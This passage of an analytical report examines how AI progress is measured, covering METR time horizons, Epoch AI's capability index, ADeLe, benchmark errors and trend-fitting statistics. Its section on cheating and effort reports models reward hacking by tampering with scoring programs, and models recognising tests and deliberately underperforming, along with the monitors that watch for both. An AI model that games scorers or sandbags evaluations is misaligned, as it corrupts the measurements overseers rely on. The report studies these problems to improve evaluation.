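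METR's revisions to its tasks add a further error. GPT-5 is 23.8 index points above the first GPT-4. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's, or 4.7 doublings. That is 5.1 points per doubling, which matches Epoch AI's rule. On the tasks METR introduced in January 2026, it was 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings, which is only 4.0 points per doubling. As an illustration, the same 15 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.1 months on the old tasks and every 3.2 months on the new ones.

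The rule is even less reliable for a single model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same ECI, but METR's January tasks gave them horizons of 214 and 320 minutes. If we start from GPT-5's 214 minutes and assume 5 points per doubling, Fable 5's score converts to a horizon of about 20 hours, and the interval around that score gives a range of 13 to 32 hours. At 4 points per doubling, the central estimate would be 31 hours. The conversion can be used to roughly check METR's doubling time against a broader set of tests, but it can't replace measuring a new model.

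### Does the scale measure amounts or only rank?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Critics doubt that any index of this kind can be linear. Such an index may put models in the right order without measuring the gaps between them, as the Mohs scale does for the hardness of minerals. That scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but diamond is several times as hard as corundum. If the ECI also gives only the order, a statement such as "progress since 2024 has been twice as fast" has no definite meaning, because it compares gaps.

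Suppose three models, released a year apart, have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, so progress looks steady. If we replace each ability θ with *e*^θ, the abilities become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The order is the same, but the second year's gain is now nearly three times the first. As long as we redraw every benchmark's curve to suit the new scale, all the predicted scores stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. The only reason to prefer the first scale is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched, which is convenient but fits real benchmarks only approximately. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether intelligence tests have the same flaw.

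Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Critics calculate that the slopes of these newer benchmarks are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and suggest that the change in tests explains part of the speed-up in the index. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones. If that change also distorts METR's results, the two measures could both show an acceleration because they share a defect.

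One reply is to tie the scale to hours of human work, which have real units, since 4 hours is twice 2 hours. If each 5 points of ECI corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon across the whole range, then equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of human time. This gives index points a meaning from outside the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle which scale to use for capability. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes on METR's January tasks) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours), released less than three months later, would exceed all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Almost nobody believes that, so the logarithm of the time seems a better scale. But the logarithm has a problem too, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equally large steps for AI.

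The second reply is that the scale can be judged by how well it predicts, whether or not its units are true ones. A straight line through past ECI scores forecasts future ECI scores, which in turn predict scores on actual benchmarks. If progress speeds up, the forecast will be too low. Ho and colleagues found that this happened in 2024, when a line drawn at the start of September would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Epoch AI likewise judged its candidate trendlines by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. On this view, "twice as fast" means that frontier models now get through the available range of benchmark difficulty in half the time. This claim is narrower than "AI is improving twice as fast", but it can be tested against results.

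Epoch AI's table of scores also allows a rough check on whether the scale is stretched, meaning that the same real gain adds more points above about 130 than below it. If it is, every group of models should appear to speed up when it crosses that level. Models that anyone can download crossed it later than the frontier did. They rose from 113.6 with Llama 2 70B in July 2023 to 129.0 with Llama 3.1 405B a year later, about 15 points a year. They then rose to 146.1 with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, about 13 points a year. They didn't speed up, which counts somewhat against a stretched scale. This evidence is weak because the early scores have wide intervals, and because developers who were catching up fast in 2023 may have slowed down later for unrelated reasons, which would hide a stretch.

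For telling the trendlines apart, the dispute matters most when the line bends. A forecaster can use a straight ECI trend to predict next year's benchmark scores without knowing what a one-point gain represents. But whether growth is superexponential depends on how the gaps between scores change, and rescaling the axis can create or remove a bend. An apparent acceleration on the index is more convincing if it also appears in measures that have their own units, provided those measures don't rely on the same kinds of task.

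### ADeLe and its 18 dimensions

Lexin Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) by describing in advance what makes a question hard, rather than inferring one difficulty for each test from the models' results. They drew on psychology to define 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects, and described each level of demand from 0 to 5 and above. In most of the knowledge dimensions, for example, level 3 corresponds to what people learn in high school and level 5 to graduate study. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 dimensions, and its ratings agreed with people's ratings on a sample of the questions.

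A model's results on these questions give it a score on every dimension. Roughly, a score of 4 in logical reasoning means the model has an even chance of correctly answering a question that demands level 4 in logical reasoning and no more than level 4 in anything else. These scores have two advantages over the ECI. Adding new models to the comparison doesn't change the scores of the old ones, and each score corresponds to a written description of what the model can do.

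An analysis of 21 language models combined the 18 dimensions into 10 groups and plotted the best scores against release dates. Progress was close to a straight line in every group except attention and scanning, with no sign of levelling off or changing pace. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models overtook strong 13- and 14-year-old pupils in every area where a comparison was possible. The result for the Volume dimension is the most useful for trendlines, because Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer the question. Except at the low end, each level represents about ten times as long as the one before, so a straight line in Volume means exponential growth in hours, which METR also found.

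The other dimensions have no such unit. Nobody can say whether the step from high-school to undergraduate knowledge is as large as the step from undergraduate to graduate knowledge, so the objection to a straight line on the ECI also applies to a straight line on those scales.

These lines are also weaker evidence against a speed-up in 2024 than they look. The analysts fitted only straight lines and judged by eye and by closeness of fit that these were enough. They had only the record-setting models among 21 to fit, so a moderate bend would be easy to miss. The set included no Claude models. All the questions were text-only and the models had no tools, so the analysis did not cover the long computer-based tasks on which METR based its finding of a faster pace.

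ADeLe also saturates. Its levels have no upper limit in principle, but no question in the first version rates above 5, and the best models have now passed 5 on every dimension. Their scores therefore depend on how reliably they answer questions that are too easy for them. Better estimates would require defining levels 6 and above, then writing questions at those levels.

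## Auditing the measurements

A measurement error changes a trendline's slope only if it affects some models more than others. If an error doubled every model's time horizon, all the points on METR's chart would move up by the same distance and the doubling time would stay the same. If it doubled only the newest model's horizon, the line would become steeper. In the trendline's equation, log₂ *h* = *a* + *T*/*d*, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes only *a*, while an error that grows with the release date changes the doubling time, *d*.

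The same error changes *d* more over a short period than over a long one. If the newest model's measured horizon is twice what it should be, that adds one false doubling. Six years at the old seven-month pace contain about ten doublings, so one false doubling hardly matters. A single year at the recent pace of 3.6 months contains only 3.3, and removing one raises the doubling time for that year to 5.1 months. The error can therefore affect whether progress appears to have sped up recently.

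### METR's own analysis choices

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note that recalculates horizons under different assumptions. METR had just fixed a mistake in how it fitted a success curve to each model's results. The fitting method included a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's steepness, β. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a curve from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to push β towards zero.

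The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore raised strong models' 50% horizons and tended to lower weak models' horizons, which made progress look a little faster than it was. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the recent pace.

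METR's choice of success curve has a larger effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. These failures weigh heavily in the fit because the usual scoring rule penalizes a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance ten times as much as one it gave a 50% chance. The fitting program reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

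METR demonstrated this by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon, the headline result, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

The note then compares eleven other ways to fit the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would distort the fit less. Another replaced the curve with each model's average success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, which suggests that estimating a separate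 slope for each model adds more noise than information.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, by accident or on purpose. To check whether this affected the results, METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five machine-learning research tasks to the suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks that Opus 4.5 had never completed.

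The evidence suggests that this is not cheating, although it looks like it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve making code run faster or a model perform better, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this type. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate.

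### Noise in the human times

The analysis also treats each task's length as exactly known. To gauge the error in these lengths, METR compared the times of different people who completed the same task, and compared advance estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task listed at 8 hours based on an estimate could easily be a 2-hour task.

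Errors in the estimated task lengths don't cancel out. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should. The 80% horizon is biased downward instead, because a long task listed as a short one produces failures where the curve predicts success.

METR tried two corrections. The first counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. For the second, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only.

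The second correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. When METR added about as much noise as the task lengths already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR's best guess is that the leading models' horizons should be reduced by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so this error would mainly distort the recent part of the trend.

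The illustrative calculations in the table below show how much the doubling time depends on Opus 4.6's horizon. Only that horizon varies, while GPT-4 stays at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. The table gives the doubling times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 (35 months) | Doubling time since GPT-5 (6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
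| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | 4.6 months | 3.4 months |
| A success curve that lowers it by 35% | 7 h 47 min | 5.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 5.0 months | 5.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5.0 months | 5.9 months |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.4 months | 10.3 months |

The three-year doubling time barely changes, while the six-month one could be anything from very fast to slower than the old trend. Opus 4.6 is an extreme case, and a single point never has this much influence on METR's trendline, which rests on many models. But the corrections all affect the newest models most, and people look at those models to judge whether the line is bending. The longer tasks of November 2026 gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which counts against the most severe row of the table.

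### Why the choice of tasks matters more

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions. Its suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. If the 4-hour tasks happen to be mostly security puzzles and the 8-hour tasks mostly machine learning, the curve partly reflects which subject a model is better at.

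METR's confidence intervals measure this uncertainty. To calculate them, METR randomly samples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon. It repeats this many times. The results often range from half the original estimate to double it. Nearly all the alternative analyses gave horizons inside that range.

Running the models more often on the same tasks wouldn't help much. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%. A model usually either can do a task or can't, so later attempts mostly repeat the first result. The 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families, and a model's results on tasks in the same family tend to be similar.

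Choosing different tasks can change the slope of a trendline even when no one has made a mistake. In January 2026, METR released a revised task suite that lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 18%. Both suites were reasonable collections of software tasks.

The wide intervals can also make differences between models look less certain than they are. METR calculates the intervals separately for each model, but a harder set of tasks would lower every model's horizon at once, so the models could still be ranked. METR's researchers therefore say that these differences are generally significant.

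### Who sets the human times

Witkin objects that METR's human times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of its staff's peers. The sample is small, with typically about four attempts per task according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

The way human times are estimated can affect the horizons much more than their doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than other professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Also counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47% but barely changed the doubling time, because old and new models shifted by similar amounts.

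METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could distort the slope of the trendline, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Stronger engineers finish sooner, so the hard tasks would be recorded as shorter than if the engineers who timed the easy tasks had done them. If the engineers on day-long tasks worked twice as fast as those on short tasks, the best models' measured horizons would be half as long as they should be, and progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. Noise produces the opposite error. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on who attempted which task, which could settle the question.

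### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

Human completion time is a useful scale only if longer tasks are harder for AI, however accurate the timings are. Human time and difficulty for AI correlate well across METR's whole suite, but Nguyen and Fithian found an exception between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

This distorts a doubling time in a way that a little algebra makes clear. Let *r* be the ability that models gain each month, and let *s* be the extra difficulty that comes with each doubling of human time. The horizon doubles whenever models have gained *s*, so the doubling time is

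*d* = *s* / *r*

If *s* is the same everywhere, steady gains in ability give a steady doubling time. Where *s* is smaller, the horizon grows faster. Suppose *d* is 4 months on most of the scale, but *s* falls to a quarter of its usual value between 2 and 30 minutes. Models would cross that range, which contains 3.9 doublings, in about 4 months instead of 16. Progress would then appear to slow down, even though *r* had not changed.

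METR's chart shows no such leap because METR's formula uses the same value of *s* everywhere. When the statisticians let *s* vary, horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same. The finding therefore changes the history of the trend, roughly from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models, more than its current level.

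Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, when put on the same scale as their own estimates of the models' abilities, match those estimates almost perfectly. The published horizons match the ability estimates more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. This suggests that METR's chart has been tracking ability, but that its labels in minutes are unreliable in one stretch. A straight line on the chart is then still evidence that ability has grown steadily, but "the horizon doubled" is less literally true than it seems for models in that stretch.

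The same distortion could return on longer tasks. A week-long task may not be harder for AI than a day-long task by the same margin that a day-long task is harder than one of a few hours. If difficulty rises slowly with human time among these longer tasks, steady progress will look like a take-off, and if it rises steeply, like a plateau. METR's formula would not reveal either distortion, but both would show up in a plot of estimated difficulty against human time, one of the diagnostics that Nguyen and Fithian recommend.

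Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. The same paper cites an earlier METR study in which human time only weakly predicted models' success on tasks that involve understanding video. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Fourteen tasks between one hour and four

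In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. Critics counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the suite METR used for most of that period, so one or two extra successes in that range could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which led the chart when METR first released it, is their main example. Its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes, even though it solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, but there were only six of these, and most were cybersecurity contests. A model with an ordinary record in other subjects but little training in hacking would have had the same result.

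METR's defenders reply that the trend doesn't depend on any single point. On a logarithmic scale, even a large error in one point changes the slope only a little. If the last point in a six-year series is wrong by a factor of 2, a seven-month doubling time becomes 6.4 or 7.8 months, and a line fitted to dozens of models moves less. A METR researcher also replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still found exponential growth.

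The reply is convincing for the long-run trend, but the critics were writing about a single year. Over a period that short, the same factor of 2 can change a doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.1, as the opening calculation showed. Fourteen tasks were enough to show that models were still improving quickly in 2025, but not whether they were improving faster than in 2024.

The critics also showed that each model's overall percentage of tasks solved, combined with an assumed slope, is enough to reproduce METR's trend. They concluded that the horizon may add little information beyond the percentage. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's result that the horizons track a general ability score. Converting the results into hours makes them easier to understand, but most of the evidence for the trend comes from how many tasks each model solves.

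### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Errors in benchmarks carry over into the indexes that combine them, such as Epoch AI's. In SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding ability, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program checks each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test.

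Epoch AI also found errors in its own mathematics test, FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so each problem is now worth 2.3 percentage points, enough to move a rounded score from 95% to 98%.

Faulty questions bend a trendline because they lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak models, which would have failed most of the questions anyway. If a tenth of the answers on a test are marked wrong whatever the model does, a model that would otherwise score 20% scores 18%, and one that would otherwise score 95% scores 85.5%. On the scale that item response theory uses, the strong model's estimated ability falls nine times as much as the weak model's. As models approach the highest score that the faulty test allows, their progress seems to stop.

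Leaked answers, by contrast, tend to make a trend too steep, because later models have had more chances to see them. Once a benchmark is public, its problems and solutions spread across the web, where developers collect training data for their next models. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. A benchmark can have both leaked answers and faulty checks. Its scores then rise partly because models remember solutions and level off partly because the checks are wrong, so the curve is a poor measure of coding ability.

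Testers can look for leaks by comparing results on public and private questions, as METR did. The case of Opus 4.6 shows that a gap between the two doesn't prove a leak, since the public questions may also differ in subject. Private questions also can't rule out a milder form of the problem, in which a model is trained heavily on tasks similar to those in the test. METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and developers have commercial reasons to train on machine learning and cybersecurity anyway. Such training gives a model a longer horizon even if it has never seen a test question, and the improvement is real only for that kind of work.

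### Cheating, tools and effort

The largest error in any of these audits comes from models that sometimes cheat during the test (reward hacking), for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

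The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace. None of the obvious ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have done the task without cheating. Leaving the attempt out removes the tasks on which cheating was easiest or most tempting.

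If models always cheated at the same rate, scoring cheating by a consistent rule would mainly shift the trendline up or down. But a model has to be fairly capable to notice how a scoring program works and exploit it. If cheating becomes more common as models improve, counting it as success steepens the trend and counting it as failure flattens it. METR has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating, but a monitor that catches more cheating than last year's also changes how new models score relative to old ones.

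Results also depend on the harness, which is the software around a model that presents the task, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores on the same day, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

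Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models, which is how the Foundation uses it. The score with OpenAI's features is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve. If a chart showed earlier models with the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features, 37 points of the apparent improvement would come from the change in setup, not from a better model.

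Keeping the same harness for every model avoids that jump, but a neutral harness may come to understate new models' abilities more than old models', because developers increasingly train models to work with their own tools. METR tested for this by running models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference from its own set-up. Harnesses evidently matter much more on some tests than on others.

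The harness is one part of elicitation, the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is. If testers fall equally short with every model, all the scores are too low but the trend is unaffected. But testers have had months to learn to work with an old model and perhaps a week with a new one, and long tasks also need more computing time. Both would lower the newest points on a chart and could make a steady trend appear to flatten.

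A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. METR says this is already a serious difficulty for tests of how models tend to behave, and warns that capable models may also moderate their performance on other evaluations. METR's monitors look for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating.

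Nobody has a reliable figure for how much ability models could hide by recognising a test and deliberately underperforming on it. Doing this convincingly takes skill, so the error would probably grow as models improve, and test scores would level off while the models kept getting better. If test scores levelled off but people kept getting more done with the same models, that would be a reason to suspect hidden ability.

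## Fitting curves and telling trendlines apart

Even if every past score were exactly right, forecasters would still have to choose which curve to draw through the scores. They decide which AI models to include and which shapes of curve to consider, then fit each shape to the data and compare the results. It is easiest to compare how closely the curves follow past data, but this is a poor guide to which curve will best predict later scores.

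### Why a close fit to the past is not enough

A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can always get closer to the data. With enough parameters, the curve passes through every point and is useless for prediction. Statisticians therefore use scores such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which reward a close fit but add a penalty for each parameter.

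A forum post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, used the AIC to compare fits to the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale. Two straight lines joined at a break did best, then a quadratic curve, then a single straight line. Software placed the break in March 2024 for the 50% horizons and in April 2024 for the 80% horizons. This is reasonable evidence that progress sped up. Forecasting from this fit also assumes that the second line will continue, which the AIC can't test. The post adds, for fun, a scenario with a second acceleration in 2029, which would fit the existing data just as well.

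A curve can also fit well and then fail within months. Researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's 50% horizons, measured in hours rather than on a logarithmic scale, and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted horizon could at most double after that date. The record at the time was about an hour and a half. By February 2026 it was 12 hours, and even the low end of METR's interval for that result, 5 hours, is more than three times the June record.

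A better test is to hide the later results. The analyst fits each curve to the models released up to some date, predicts the results of later models, and records the error, then moves the date forward by one model and repeats. Statisticians call this expanding-window validation. Like a forecaster, the analyst has to predict results without using them to fit the curve, and over-flexible curves usually do badly at this.

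### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. It compared eight curves, where *y* is the measure and *t* is the number of years since the first model.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
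| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Joined lines | one line, or two that meet | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | rises, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | grows exponentially itself |
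| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

For METR's data, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so the single line means exponential growth and the last five curves are all superexponential.

The test on the ECI started with the models released up to June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. A longer period would have been a harder test, but there are too few years of data for one. To check how firm each winner's lead was, Epoch AI dropped one model, or one block of days, at a time and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the leading group.

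Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. A single line did best on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a moderate change of pace.

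The three positive results are not independent. The mathematics index shares several tests with the ECI, including FrontierMath, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* warns that the ECI and METR's horizons may share a flaw. Hindsight may also have helped the winning curve. Nobody in early 2024 would have proposed a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed. Leaving later results out of the fit keeps them from affecting a curve's parameters, but the analyst has still seen them when choosing which curves to try.

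The list also has no curve that levels off. The two shapes with a change of slope could have fit a slowdown, but the other six allow only a steady or rising pace. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up on tasks a computer can check, but weak evidence against a future plateau. Several superexponential shapes predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

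In September 2026 Epoch AI published a forecast that extended the straight line for reasoning models to January 2027 and gave a 90% prediction interval for the next record on each date. For 12 November, the line was at 168.0 and the interval ran from 164.5 to 174.1. The highest score that Zvi reported that month, Claude Fable 5.2's 173.4, is just below the top of that interval. That is consistent with the straight line, but an early sign of acceleration would also appear there. The comparison is less exact because Epoch AI changed its method on 4 November. The interval is also wide, so a model would have to arrive about five months ahead of the trend to score above it.

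### The same past, different futures

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from February 2026 fitted four shapes to the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, so that uncertainty about the tasks carried over into the trend. METR instead estimates the horizons first and then draws its trendline.

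All four curves fitted almost equally well, with nearly the same scores on held-out results and equally accurate predicted probabilities of success. But their forecasts differ widely. On the saturating curve, models almost never reach tasks that take a person a month. On an even mix of the quadratic and power-law curves, they reach tasks that take a person 125 years, at 80% success, in 2030 or 2031. On the straight line, they reach them about 1.7 years later. The reanalyst concluded that a forecast from these data depends heavily on which curve the forecaster believed in beforehand.

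A METR researcher replied that including models going back to 2019 would probably count against some of the shapes. The reanalyst added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

The reanalysis also found that tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. This particularly affects the 80% horizon, which METR estimated at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute for tasks picked at random. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from how the two models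 treated tasks whose lengths are only estimates. The choice moved the forecast for 125-year tasks by only about 0.9 years, because it changes the level of the trend far more than its slope.

Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose progress follows a quadratic whose squared term has coefficient *c*, and an analyst fits a straight line to *T* years of it. Within the data, the gap between the two is widest at the ends, where it is *cT*²/6. After another *T* years it is 13*cT*²/6, or 13 times as wide. If the line is half a doubling off at the end of a two-year record, nobody would notice among the ordinary scatter of models. Two years later it is 6.5 doublings off, a factor of 90.

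The reanalysis is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's result. An analyst can detect a past break by comparing a slow period with a fast one, and there are now years of data on both. Telling a straight line from a gentle upward bend requires finding a change within the fast period, which is short and noisy. Most of the models in the reanalysis came from that period. METR drew the same distinction in its 2025 estimate of when models would manage one-month tasks. It recalculated the date 10,000 times with small random changes to the data, but warned that this did not cover the sources of most of its uncertainty, which were possible changes in the trend and how well its tasks represent real work.

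METR's November 2026 update has since weakened the case for an early plateau. It is much less useful for telling the straight line from the curves that bend upward.

### How long it takes to tell trendlines apart

The following illustrative calculation estimates how long forecasters must wait. Suppose testers measure 12 leading models a year, evenly spaced, and each model's horizon lies off the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ doublings. For *n* models spread over *T* years, the standard error of the fitted slope is

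SE = σ / √(*nT*²/12)

With *n* = 12*T*, this simplifies to

SE = σ / *T*^1.5 doublings a year

A σ of 0.8 means a typical model is off the trend by a factor of about 1.7. A three-month doubling time gives four doublings a year and a four-month doubling time gives three, so the slopes differ by one doubling a year. That difference equals two standard errors when 2 × 0.8 / *T*^1.5 = 1, which gives *T* = 1.37 years, or about 16 months. By then the horizon has grown 17-fold on the slower trend and 44-fold on the faster one.

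Finding a bend is harder than measuring a slope. The standard error of the yearly change in slope is about 7.7σ / *T*^2.5, which is much larger than the error of the slope when *T* is small. The last row of the table applies this formula to the superexponential path whose doubling time starts at four months and shortens by 10% with each doubling.

| Trendlines to tell apart | Wait | Growth of the horizon in that time |
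|---|---|---|
| Plateau or doubling every 4 months | 8 months | none or 4-fold |
| Doubling every 7 months or every 4 | 14 months | 4-fold or 11-fold |
| Doubling every 4 months or every 3 | 16 months | 17-fold or 44-fold |
| Any steady pace or the superexponential path | 25 months | about 630-fold on the superexponential path |

Starting from 16-hour tasks, models on the superexponential path would reach tasks of about five working years before the bend stood out from the noise. A plateau would be the easiest change to recognise, along with a rise in pace from three to six doublings a year. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress at one laboratory had doubled. If public models matched that, the change should show up within about eight months of its start.

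These waits are optimistic because a difference of exactly two standard errors produces a clear result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of telling three months from four, the wait is 21 months. The scatter may also be correlated across models. If METR's longest tasks suit the newest models, the results for those models will all be off in the same direction, and testing more of them won't help.

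Reducing the scatter would shorten the wait most. Halving σ cuts the wait from 16 months to 10, while doubling the number of models cuts it only to 13. The ECI may already have less scatter. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September table lie about 1.2 points, or roughly a quarter of a doubling, from their trendline. With that scatter, the same comparison would take eight to ten months, even with only seven or eight such models a year. But a record-setter can't score below the previous record, so the true scatter is probably larger.

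Forecasters could also shorten the wait by assuming that the new trend starts exactly where the old one ended. If they know that point well, the standard error halves and the wait again falls to 10 months. But the assumption would have failed in 2024, because reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope.

Ho and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with simulated data. Their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. In their example settings, they generated 60 models a year with a scatter of 0.05 capability units, or about a quarter of a doubling by their conversion. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using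 it as a prompt for further investigation, which is sensible given how often it raises false alarms.

### Traps in choosing the data

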